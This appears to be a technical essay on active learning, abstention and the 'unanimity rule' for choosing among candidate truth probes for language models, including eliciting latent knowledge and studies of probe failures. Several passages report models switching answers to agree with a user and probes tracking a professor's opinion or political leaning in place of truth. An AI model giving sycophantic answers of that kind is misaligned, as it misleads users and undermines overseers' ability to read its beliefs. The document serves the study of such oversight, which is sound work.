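Neither remedy works well if the checkers share their mistakes. Suppose they all believe the popular errors. Probe B, which tracks popular belief, then fits every label, while probe A, which tracks truth, contradicts one label for each popular error in the sample. More labels only make B look better. A survives if the tolerance is large enough to cover all the checkers' errors, but the builder can't work out from the labels how large that is.

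### Removing hypotheses by comparison

The builder usually doesn't know how often labels are wrong, so a fixed tolerance is partly a guess. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, avoid this guess by comparing hypotheses. Their algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), is a version of CAL that assumes only that question-label pairs come independently from one fixed distribution. *Agnostic* means that no hypothesis has to fit perfectly.

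1. Draw random questions from the current disagreement region and get their labels.
2. For each surviving hypothesis, calculate a lower and an upper bound on its error rate in that region. All the bounds must hold at once with high probability.
3. Remove every hypothesis whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
4. If the disagreement region is still more than half its size at the start of the round, get more labels and repeat steps 2 and 3. Otherwise, start a new round with the smaller region.

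The algorithm stops when the remaining uncertainty could change the overall error rate by at most ε, and it returns the hypothesis with the smallest upper bound.

Suppose 200 labels from the disagreement region contradict probe A 5 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 40 percent. With five probes and 95 percent confidence, a standard bound puts each true rate within 11.5 percentage points of the observed one. A's rate is therefore at most 16.5 percent and C's is at least 28.5 percent, so the algorithm removes C. B's could be as low as 8.5 percent, so B stays. If the observed rates are the same after 800 labels, the margin is 5.8 points, and the algorithm removes B as well. (This ignores a small correction for checking the bounds repeatedly.)

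Comparing the surviving hypotheses' error rates inside the disagreement region is enough to find the best one overall. They give the same answers everywhere else, so they make the same mistakes there.

If A² stops, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis whose error rate is within ε of the best in the set. It never needs many more labels than labelling randomly chosen examples would. For cut-offs on a line, the number of labels still grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε if label errors are rare enough compared with ε. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) credits Hanneke with showing that the disagreement coefficient also determines A²'s worst-case performance.

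But the savings disappear when errors are common. If the best hypothesis has error rate η, every active learner needs at least on the order of η²/ε² labels in the worst case to get within ε of that rate. For η = 2 percent, getting within 0.1 percentage points takes on the order of 400 labels, and getting within 0.01 points takes on the order of 40,000.

Balcan and colleagues also warn that most methods for choosing which examples to label are "noise seeking", because the most informative examples are often the ones people find hardest to label. Suppose that labeling every statement would produce 2 percent wrong labels, all within a disagreement region that covers 10 percent of statements. If the builder labels only that region, 20 percent of the labels will be wrong.

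"Agnostic Active Learning" also reports that, for some sets of hypotheses, A² can find a nearly optimal hypothesis with fewer labels than it would take to measure that hypothesis's error rate to the same precision. A builder may therefore know that no probe in the set is much better than the chosen one without knowing whether the chosen one is accurate.

### Abstaining with a tolerance

A² returns a single hypothesis that gives an answer for every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *low-error selective strategy* (LESS), which Gelbhart and El-Yaniv describe in full, can abstain. It has three steps.

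1. Find the hypothesis with the lowest error rate on the m labelled questions.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose error rate on those questions is higher by no more than a tolerance.
3. Answer a new question if all the hypotheses kept agree on it. Otherwise abstain.

The tolerance is

4√((2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m),

where d is the VC dimension of the set. In terms of the disbelief index described earlier, the learner answers when the index exceeds the tolerance. The formula comes from a general bound on how far any hypothesis's error rate on the sample can differ from its error rate on the whole distribution, so it doesn't require the builder to know how many labels are wrong.

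For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance stays above 100 percentage points until the builder has about 2,400 labels. Until then, LESS can't remove any probe, even one that contradicts every label. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved version, ILESS, uses a smaller tolerance when the best hypothesis fits the labels well. The table gives the tolerances in percentage points.

| Labels | LESS | ILESS, best probe fits every label | ILESS, best probe contradicts 2% |
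|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53 | 16 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Both versions are *pointwise-competitive* with high probability, which means that whenever the learner answers, it gives the same answer as the best hypothesis in the set. The best hypothesis is the one that disagrees with the labels least often over the whole distribution. How useful this guarantee is depends on why that hypothesis disagrees with the labels.

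If the true hypothesis is in the set and the label errors are random, as in the 2 percent example, the true hypothesis is the best one. Every answer is then correct with high probability, which nearly restores the original guarantee. If the labels repeat popular errors, the best hypothesis is probe B, and LESS's answers are guaranteed to agree with B. If no hypothesis is always right, the answers may include the best one's mistakes. If the best hypothesis errs on 2 percent of questions and the learner answers 60 percent of them, up to 3.3 percent of its answers could be wrong.

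Abstention may also stop falling as labels accumulate. Suppose one probe errs on 2 percent of statements, all about law, and another errs on a different 2 percent, all about medicine. They are equally accurate, so more random labels won't reliably separate them, and a pointwise-competitive learner must abstain on the 4 percent where they disagree. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's bound on ILESS's abstention rate allows for this. When the disagreement coefficient is small, the bound is roughly the best hypothesis's error rate plus a term that shrinks as 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors.

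*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops realizability in a different way, by assigning penalties to both mistakes and abstentions and limiting the learner's regret. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for an abstention, for example, a learner should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 10 percent. KWIK corresponds to an infinite penalty for mistakes, provided the learner sees a label on every round. A finite penalty suits a spam filter, but it allows some mistakes and so gives up the guarantee that made KWIK attractive for safety.

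### Fewer abstentions and more mistakes

The limit on KWIK abstentions holds even if the true hypothesis was never in the set. Li and colleagues require this in their definition, but they don't require the answers to be accurate in that case. The earlier counting argument still works for the enumeration algorithm, because the algorithm abstains only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, and each abstention removes a hypothesis.

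If probe A is missing from the start of the earlier run of seven questions, the learner still abstains on the Titanic and on the claim about the brain, and the labels for those two questions remove E, B and D. This leaves only C, which tracks what a character in the prompt endorses. The learner then correctly rejects the claim about bats, because the zoologist rejects it. But it wrongly answers "true" about the goldfish and the Great Wall, because the pet-shop owner and the tour guide agree with those claims.

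Removing A from the set reduces the learner's abstentions from three to two but increases its mistakes from zero to two. A builder who judged the learner by how often it abstained would prefer the version without A. A low abstention rate is therefore no evidence that the set contains the true hypothesis. A learner whose set contains only one hypothesis never abstains, even if that hypothesis is false.

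Sometimes the labels reveal that the correct hypothesis is missing. In the earlier example about distances to an unknown point, two labels left only (3, 4) and (3, −4) as candidates, which predict distances of 0 and 8 for the question (3, 4). If the label is 2, both are wrong and the version space is empty, which proves that the correct hypothesis was not in the set. The limit on abstentions still applies, so the enumeration algorithm can't abstain forever, and the builder has to stop using it or start again with a larger set.

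As noted earlier, true-or-false labels on disputed questions never empty the version space. An initial batch of labelled statements can empty it, but only if the set of probes is too small to fit every possible labelling. The full set of linear probes in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of 300 statements, while probes restricted to ten chosen directions can produce only about 10¹⁷ of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible labellings. If the truth doesn't depend on those ten directions in the way the builder assumed, very probably no probe will fit. Narrowing the set makes it more likely that the true probe is missing, but also more likely that the builder will discover this.

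The sample will not reveal that the true hypothesis is missing if that hypothesis differs from the surviving ones only on kinds of statements outside the sample. The surviving hypotheses may all give the same wrong answer on those statements, in which case a learner following the unanimity rule never requests a label.

### Checking answers at random

The obvious remedy is to have a person check a random sample of the unanimous answers. Suppose the person checks 299 and finds no errors. If at least 1 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, the probability of finding none would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5 percent. The audit therefore supports an error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but stronger claims require checking many more answers.

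| Error rate to rule out | Answers to check, all correct | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 |

An audit can't restore the guarantee that no answer is wrong. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, checking 299 answers has only about a 3 percent chance of finding an error. But a single confirmed error shows that the true hypothesis is not among the survivors, because every survivor gave that wrong answer.

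The result covers only answers like those the person checked. An audit of encyclopedia statements doesn't support any claim about a quiz on popular errors. It also doesn't cover questions that the learner abstained on during the audit but began answering after later labels eliminated the hypotheses that disagreed. If the builder changes the set of probes after finding an error, the new set needs a fresh audit.

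The checks also have to be more reliable than ordinary labels. If 2 percent of the auditor's verdicts are wrong, about six of 299 correct answers will look like errors, and the chance of an audit with no apparent errors is only about 0.2 percent. Someone has to recheck each apparent error. An auditor can also approve a wrong answer, for example because they believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. This mistake is worse, because nobody reviews an answer that seems fine.

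Taylor and colleagues would ideally like the learner itself to notice when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses model well, and to flag the affected predictions. They also suggest replacing competing hypotheses with a single joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Useful guarantees might then need only a "grain of truth", meaning that the distribution is a mixture that includes a good distribution. This is still a form of realizability, and they add that exact reasoning with such a distribution would be intractable.

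### Agnostic KWIK learning

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the requirement that some hypothesis is exactly right. If the best hypothesis is never further than D from the correct answer, an agnostic KWIK learner's answers may be off by up to a fixed multiple of D, plus ε. The learner must still abstain only a limited number of times.

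For a finite set and exact labels, a small change to enumeration achieves this with a multiple of 2.

1. When a question arrives, find the highest and lowest answers among the surviving hypotheses.
2. If they are no more than 2D + 2ε apart, output the midpoint.
3. Otherwise, abstain, observe the label and remove every hypothesis that differs from it by more than D.

The best hypothesis always survives. When the learner answers, the best hypothesis is within D + ε of the midpoint and the truth is within D of the best hypothesis, so the error is at most 2D + ε. When the learner abstains, the highest and lowest answers are more than 2D apart. The label can't be within D of both, so the learner eliminates at least one hypothesis. There are again at most K − 1 abstentions.

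This helps with probabilities, costs and distances, but not with true-or-false answers. A hypothesis that is wrong about even one statement is off by 1 on that statement, so D equals 1 and any answer is allowed.

Szita and Szepesvári showed that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still gives an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, so an agent can explore sensibly with a model that is only approximately right. But they also found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues cite linear hypotheses, which may need a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions.

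The following construction shows how a small error can have such a large effect. In 4,096 dimensions, we can choose more than 10¹⁷ vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular to each other, meaning that the product w·x of any two lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the environment presents them one at a time. The correct answer is 0 for every vector except possibly one, for which it is 1.

Some linear function is always within 0.2 of the truth here. If there is no exception, weights of zero are exactly right. If there is one, using the exceptional vector as the weights gives 1 on that vector and values between −0.2 and 0.2 on the others. With D = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the learner's answers must be within 0.45 of the correct ones. Until the exception turns up, any new vector could be it, so the correct answer could be 0 or 1. No number is within 0.45 of both, so the learner has to abstain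 on every vector until then, which may take more than 10¹⁷ questions. If a linear function were exactly right, 4,096 labels would be enough.

*Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) quotes a similar result for reinforcement learning. Any algorithm needs exponentially many trial runs to find a nearly optimal policy once the best linear function's error exceeds a threshold that shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

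### Can a learner extend its own labels?

A learner that is never wrong could seemingly use its own answers as new labels. One argument in AI alignment research is that this would lead to an implausibly powerful system, so such learners probably can't exist. The argument is a response to a report by the Alignment Research Center on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of finding out what an AI system has represented internally about the world.

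In the report's main example, an AI system controls a vault that holds a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the cameras will show, and a *reporter* reads the predictor's internal computations to answer whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can answer this question in an *easy set* of cases, such as plans that use only one of the vault's mechanisms. The argument assumes a method that works for at least one easy set and for the larger sets that the steps below build from it. Given a suitable predictor and labels from one of these sets, the method finds a reporter that is *conservative* (it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no") and *helpful* (it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside that set). The reporter may wrongly answer "no", so a "no" works much like an abstention.

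1. Collect human labels on the easy set and find a conservative, helpful reporter.
2. Add the new "yes" cases to the easy set. They are all correct, because the reporter is conservative.
3. Train a new predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and find another reporter that is helpful relative to the larger set.
4. Answer "yes" whenever any of the reporters does. The combination is still conservative.
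5. Repeat until nothing changes.

If a suitable predictor always exists while any case remains unsettled, the process can stop only when it has settled every case. According to the argument, this is hard to believe, because unfamiliar cases force people to adjust their concepts, and how they do so depends on what they value. At a paragliding event that distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots, an experienced pilot arrived from abroad without the local licence. The organisers had several sensible ways to classify this pilot and chose one that suited their purposes. A finite set of labels on plain factual questions doesn't seem to contain information about such values and purposes.

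The authors conclude that a never-wrong method either doesn't generalise at all or generalises much too far. They believe such a method is impossible but say they have no formal proof. They also haven't shown that the repeated process converges.

One of several objections from commenters was that a process can make progress forever without settling every case. Suppose the task is to tell whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and each new reporter can handle essays with one more blank space at the end than the last reporter could. Every step settles new cases, but they are all essays padded with spaces. The authors accepted this and suggested that the argument may need a method that settles a fixed share of the remaining cases at each step, which is a much stronger assumption.

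Others objected that the process creates information from nothing. If a reporter can justify a new "yes" from the original labels, then adding that "yes" as a label teaches it nothing new. The authors agreed that no method can do better than an ideal use of the evidence, but replied that the steps might be a slow way of computing what the original labels already imply, and nobody knows how much they imply.

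If realizability holds, the unanimity rule is never wrong, and it usually answers some questions outside the labelled set. But when the hypothesis set is fixed, adding a unanimous answer as a label removes no survivors, since they all gave that answer. For linear probes, adding a vector inside the cone doesn't widen it. A second round therefore answers no new questions, and the process stops at the edge of the disagreement region. The rule is helpful relative to the first set of labels but not relative to the enlarged one, so it doesn't meet the assumption the argument depends on. New predictors could supply new hypotheses, but the unanimous answers of the enlarged hypothesis set are guaranteed to be correct only if one of its members is true.

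A related objection starts from two possible worlds with the same labels but different correct answers to some further question. A learner that must never be wrong has to decline that question. The authors replied that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning, which can tell cats from dogs. This reply seems weak because the two-worlds argument rules out only a guarantee of zero error, which ordinary machine learning doesn't offer. El-Yaniv and Wiener used the same reasoning to prove that a rule that never errs must abstain on every disputed question.

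Small error rates also cause trouble. One commenter considered a predictor that errs once in 1,024 decisions, applied to a system with 20 switches and so about a million possible states. After about half a million extensions, the chance that every label is still correct is less than 1 in 10²²². The authors suggested combining several reporters, each 99 percent reliable, and accepting only cases where they agree. They conceded that reporters trained on the same data may not fail independently, and proposed giving them different sensors, such as cameras, lidar and microphones. A critic replied that reporters can each be 99 percent reliable and still all err on the same 1 percent of cases, and that no two sensors are completely independent. Surviving hypotheses can likewise agree on a wrong answer when none of them is true.

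A commenter proposed that a learner give no verdict on cases unlike its training data. If every pilot in the data was either both licensed and experienced or neither, the learner should notice that the foreign pilot is only one of these and abstain. The authors replied with the example of surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. All the organs would look healthy, but the dog could no longer digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond, though, is as good as the original. They argued that a system must know what people care about in dogs and in diamonds to know that the change matters only for the dog.

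A learner that keeps several hypotheses can abstain without an explicit account of human values, but only if its set includes the right hypotheses. If one surviving hypothesis defines a dog's health by the state of its organs and another by whether it will live, they disagree about the mirror-image dog and the learner abstains. If every surviving hypothesis uses only the organs, the learner classifies the dog as healthy.

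## What the guarantees imply for truth probes

A builder with several candidate probes can apply the unanimity rule in six steps. Most of the work is making each probe specific enough to rule out and stating exactly how far an answer can be trusted.

1. Write down each probe completely: its weights, the layer and word position it reads, the wording of the prompt, and any averages it subtracts from the activations.
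2. Fix each probe's sign and threshold, or list every version worth considering as a separate hypothesis.
3. Collect trusted labels and remove every probe that contradicts one. If some labels may be wrong, allow a few contradictions.
4. Answer a new statement only if all the surviving probes agree about it.
5. After an abstention, get a trusted label if anybody can supply one, and return to step 3. If nobody can, record the dispute as unsettled.
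6. Record with each answer which probes agreed and which guarantee the builder is claiming.

An entry for step 6 might read: "The answer is 'true' because A and B agree. It is correct if A or B is right about every medical statement. There is no guaranteed limit on abstentions, because nobody can label the statements on which they disagree."

The averages in step 1 are easy to overlook. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the common practice of subtracting the average training activation before fitting each probe. If the builder recalculates that average for every new batch, the probe can classify the same statement as true in one batch and false in the next. Such a probe isn't a fixed hypothesis, so a label that contradicts it in one batch doesn't rule it out in another.

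The prompt matters for a similar reason. Poulis and colleagues fitted some probes to bare statements and others to the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of weights were almost at right angles in some layers. A probe that matched a hundred labels under one prompt has therefore not been tested under the other.

### Signs and thresholds

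Methods that find a direction without labels do not determine its sign. Weights w and −w lie along the same line but give opposite answers to every statement. The builder can put both versions on the list, which adds at most one abstention. The two versions disagree on the first statement, so the probe abstains, and that statement's label then removes exactly one member of each pair. Five directions with 20 possible thresholds each make 100 rules, or 200 with their opposites. The general limit for 200 hypotheses is 199 abstentions, but here the limit is 100, one for the first label and 99 for the 100 rules that remain.

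A probe's sign can be right for the easy statements used to choose it and wrong for other statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one number is smaller. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists the published accuracies as 7 percent for Llama-2-13B and 55 percent for Llama-2-70B. Reversing the sign of the 13B probe would raise its accuracy on "smaller than" statements to 93 percent but sharply lower it on "larger than" statements. Neither version of the probe is the true hypothesis, and labels from both datasets would rule out both versions.

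*How High Is 0.6?* also trained a classifier that used only the wording of the statements, and its accuracy on the same transfer was zero. This could have happened if the classifier learned the rule "true if the larger number comes first", which is right about every "larger than" statement and wrong about every "smaller than" one.

Thresholds cause a less visible problem, because researchers usually report *AUROC*, which ignores them. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is exactly reversed. Suppose a probe with its threshold at zero scores true hard statements between 3 and 5 and false ones between 1 and 2. Its AUROC on these statements is a perfect 1, but it classifies all of them as true, including the false ones.

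### One hundred easy labels

Suppose the builder starts with the five probes from the first section and labels 100 easy statements about health, all of which most people get right. Probe C, which follows a character in the prompt, contradicts 9 of the labels. Probe D, which responds to official wording, contradicts 38, and probe E, which responds to sentiment, contradicts 44. That leaves A, which tracks truth, and B, which tracks popular belief. The builder then turns to 500 hard statements, and most people are wrong about 140 of them. (All these numbers are invented.)

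| Situation | Answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B survive; nobody can label a dispute | 360 | 0 | 140 |
| A and B survive; a person correctly labels the first dispute | 499 | 0 | 1 |
| A was never on the list; B survives alone | 500 | 140 | 0 |

Labeling more easy statements wouldn't have helped the builder choose between A and B, because both probes classify all such statements correctly. Assigning probabilities to the probes doesn't help either, because a label that both predict leaves the ratio of those probabilities unchanged. Both probes would also score perfectly on a held-out test of easy statements.

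The trouble comes from how the builder chose the statements. If 28 percent of the easy statements had been popular errors, as with the hard ones, the chance of drawing 100 with no errors would have been less than one in 100 trillion. Even at 1 percent, 300 labels would have removed B about 95 percent of the time. But statements are often easy to label because people already know the right answer, so a builder looking for reliable labels tends to collect statements on which truth and belief agree. A builder who suspects B should look for popular errors that a reference book corrects.

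### When nobody can settle a dispute

The limit of K − 1 abstentions holds only if the learner gets a label after every abstention, because each of those labels removes at least one hypothesis. With only A and B left, the limit would allow one more abstention. Without labels on disputed statements, B is never removed, and the learner keeps abstaining on about 2,800 of every 10,000 further hard statements of the same kind. The answers it does give remain correct, because A is still among the survivors.

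Occasional labels restore a weaker limit, which applies to the average number of abstentions. Suppose each disputed statement gets a label with probability q, independent of the statement and of earlier events. The learner then abstains 1/q times on average for each label it gets, and each label removes at least one probe, so the average total is at most (K − 1)/q. With five probes and a 5 percent chance of a label, that is 80 abstentions.

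The phrase "whatever the statement is" matters here because a person may be able to settle nearly every dispute between truth and official wording, but none between truth and a probe that differs from it only on statements people can't check. For that second pair, q is zero, and the average over all disputes doesn't reveal it.

The table lists the assumptions alongside the guarantees. For the table, we assume K probes at the start, true-or-false questions, and the strict rule, which removes a probe after one contradiction.

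| What holds | Unanimous answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| A true probe is on the list, all labels are correct, and every dispute gets a label | Always correct | At most K − 1, in any order of questions |
| A true probe is on the list and all labels are correct, but a dispute gets a label only with probability q, whatever its content | Always correct | On average at most (K − 1)/q |
| A true probe is on the list and all labels are correct, but no dispute gets a label | Always correct | No limit |
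| A true probe is on the list, and the builder has n correct labels on random statements from the same source as the questions | Always correct | On average at most a share (K − 1)/(n + 1) of questions |
| One probe is right about the labelled source, but no probe is right about the new source | May be wrong | At most K − 1 if every dispute gets a label; rates measured on the old source don't apply |
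| A wrong label has removed the only true probe | May be wrong | At most K − 1 if every dispute gets a label |
| No true probe was ever on the list | May be wrong | At most K − 1 if every dispute gets a label |

Every row with reliable answers requires a true probe on the list.

### Is a true probe on the list?

Burns and colleagues (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which looks for a truth direction without labels. It pairs each claim with a "yes" and a "no" and fits a probe that gives the two versions confident, opposite answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues objected in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that other features of a text also take opposite values on the two versions. They showed that CCS can settle on a feature more prominent than truth, such as whether a claim agrees with the opinion of a character in the prompt. Probe C in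 the example is this kind of probe.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) extended the objection to more methods and more realistic data. The researchers used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Some methods prompted the model. Others fitted probes with CCS, or took the direction along which the "yes" and "no" versions differed most (the first principal component). The researchers also trained an *easy-to-hard* probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, the same "larger than" statements as above, and applied it to harder tasks.

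They also combined 128 or 256 probes at a time, using either random directions or the leading principal components. In an accompanying post, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain that they did this because one of the predictors might correspond to the truth, which amounts to hoping that realizability holds. But they combined the probes by adding up weighted scores. One scheme weighted each probe 1 or −1 according to whether it agreed with the rest of the group on most examples. The other favoured probes that did well on the easy comparisons.

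In a weighted sum, many weak probes can outweigh a good one. Under the second scheme, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy data gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. If one of 128 probes scores 0.9 and the other 127 score 0.6, the others together have about six times its weight. The unanimity rule would abstain whenever the good probe disagreed with the rest, provided the good probe was among the survivors.

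The main experiments tested whether the methods followed truth or some other feature:

- *Sycophancy.* The model saw two solutions to a school maths problem, one of them correct. A sentence in the prompt reported that a professor had given the answer from one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- *Style.* Extra punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.
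- *Politics.* Statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the output of every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better.
- *Online comments.* When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method tracked toxicity about as well or better. The ensembles that had avoided the political feature did not avoid this one. The exception was a prompting method that reuses the model's own earlier answers as examples.

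If anything, these results overstate how well the methods that use no labels perform, because the researchers chose each probe's sign to give the higher AUROC, which requires knowing the correct answers.

One result was more encouraging. In a test of detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger model. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99 percent of its training examples were safe. With the smaller model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

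Canavan and colleagues weighted their probes and did not test abstention, so their study does not test the unanimity rule. It does provide evidence about whether a true probe is likely to be among the candidates, but that evidence is indirect, since an ensemble can do badly even when one of its members does well. The study also makes probes B and C look more realistic, because it shows that methods in current use do find political leaning and a professor's opinion when the builder wants truth.

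A builder also could not feed those 128 probes straight into the procedure, because strict elimination discards a probe after one mistake. A probe that classifies 90 percent of statements correctly survives 100 random labels about once in 38,000 attempts, and one that classifies 99 percent correctly survives 37 percent of the time. Strict elimination will therefore usually discard even a very good probe. Tolerating some contradictions keeps that probe, but the procedure can then give a wrong answer when all the surviving probes make the same mistake.

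### From easy statements to hard ones

The most favourable evidence on transfer comes from *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated and combined statements, exam questions and trivia. Transfer was better in more capable models. Probes trained on positive statements transferred to negated ones on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. This gives some reason to expect better results from the much stronger models of 2026. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, whereas a true hypothesis must make no errors.

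Bao and colleagues also tried a form of abstention, using a single probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Without the filter, 55 percent of the answers were correct. The probe kept 80 percent of all the answers, and 64 percent of those were correct. The filter was useful, since about four in five of the discarded answers were wrong, but more than a third of the answers it kept were also wrong. In their limitations section, they add that such probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted belief and objective truth, so in the terms of the example, their labels had not separated A from B.

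Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder while keeping the subject the same. The simplest statements place a city in a country. Harder ones require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, which is still far from perfect but shows that the activations contained some information the first probe missed. On arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59 under one of the prompts.

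This is a harder problem than choosing among survivors. If no linear probe at that layer classifies the counting statements correctly, the full linear class doesn't contain the true hypothesis, so adding more such probes to the list won't supply it. Poulis and colleagues note that the information might have a nonlinear form or be spread over several words, which their probes could miss because they read only the final position. They tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

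In their work, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in some early layers also almost always classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Labeling one or two negated statements would rule out most of those probes, so a builder should include some in the first batch.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model contains some directions that track truth in many subjects and others that track it in only one, and that training on one subject yields a probe that mixes the two kinds. This would reconcile the successes of truth probes with their failures. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the subjects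 did well on all of them.

The sycophancy test measures whether a model switches its answer to match a user's, which is slightly different from whether the answer is true. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answer to a science or maths question, then asked again after an invented user with a relevant degree had stated a preferred answer. They counted any switch to that answer as a lie, even if the original answer was wrong. Still, a builder who wants to know when a model is merely agreeing with someone would want a probe to pass this test. Base models showed a smaller gap. Probes trained on the other subjects reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

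This is better news for the unanimity rule than for a builder who has to choose one probe, because the rule needs a general direction to be on the list but doesn't need anyone to identify it. Ying and colleagues also used a technique that could help to fill the list. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another to what was left. The first five probes they fitted this way to all the subjects together were at right angles and had high accuracy across subjects. But fitting them required labels from every subject, including those on which narrower probes fail. A builder with labels only for easy facts can generate many directions the same way, but won't know whether any of them is general.

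Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven tasks, which included trivia, biology and mathematics questions. For most pairs of tasks, the probes' weights pointed in very different directions, and probes transferred mainly between similar tasks, such as two collections of trivia. A probe trained on six tasks together didn't work well on the seventh.

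Limiting the probes to a few chosen directions makes abstention rarer, and one of their tests is relevant to that restriction. They looked for the best combination of the probe directions from six tasks to use on the remaining task, and it did worse than a probe trained directly on that task. A builder who chose ten directions from easy tasks could therefore exclude the best probe for a hard task before collecting any labels for it. Training on all seven tasks did nearly as well as training on each alone, which fits what Ying and colleagues found. In both studies, a direction that works broadly seems to exist, but finding it required labels from the target task.

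### Labels that are right about the world

The previous section covered the effects of mistakes that checkers share. Correct labels can also rule out the probe a builder wants, if the model is misinformed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model may never have learned anything about Bissau, and no probe can read a fact from activations that don't contain it.

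If a model has learned the wrong country for a place, a probe that perfectly reads what the model represents as true will contradict the map, so a trusted label based on the map will eliminate that probe. "What is true" and "what this model represents as true" are different hypotheses, and the builder has to decide which one the labels should select. If the target is truth, realizability can hold only on subjects where the activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Selecting a probe for what the model represents as true requires a different kind of label, since a reference book doesn't record what a model has learned.

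### Statements that are neither true nor false

So far every question has had a true-or-false answer. When a statement has no such answer, no binary hypothesis can be correct, and agreement among the probes is not evidence for the answer they give. For example, "The right to bear arms should be recognised as a fundamental component of personal liberty" expresses a political value. All five probes will classify it anyway, and if they agree, the learner will report an answer.

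Canavan and colleagues tested this case by mixing maths solutions with political claims of that sort. Ideally, the maths solutions would get extreme scores and the political claims would cluster in the middle. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, which approaches 100 percent in the ideal case and is 50 percent when both kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores. Every method that used no labels on the hard data stayed below 60 percent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. One prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

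Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested truth probes on 16 open models, using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They used conformal prediction to let three kinds of binary probe abstain, but the probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. A probe with a third answer, "neither", did better and transferred better to other topics. Here "neither" means that the model has no information, so these statements differ from political claims, which would have no factual answer however much the model had learned.

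Some truth-value gaps come from language itself. If three of five patients improved, neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models about 100 scenarios like this in *Neither True nor False*, allowing "neither" as an answer. Each model recognised the gap in both sentences in at most 15 percent of scenarios, and the models judged the negative sentence false 84 percent of the time. These results suggest that a builder shouldn't rely on the model to filter out such statements, but they come from answers to prompts, so they don't show what a probe would find in the activations.

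One remedy is to let hypotheses give three answers. The unanimity rule and the limit of K − 1 still apply, because neither proof depends on the number of possible answers. Another remedy is to define the second answer as "not true" instead of "false". Every statement then has a correct answer, including the one about the patients, but users would have to remember that "not true" doesn't imply that the opposite statement is true.

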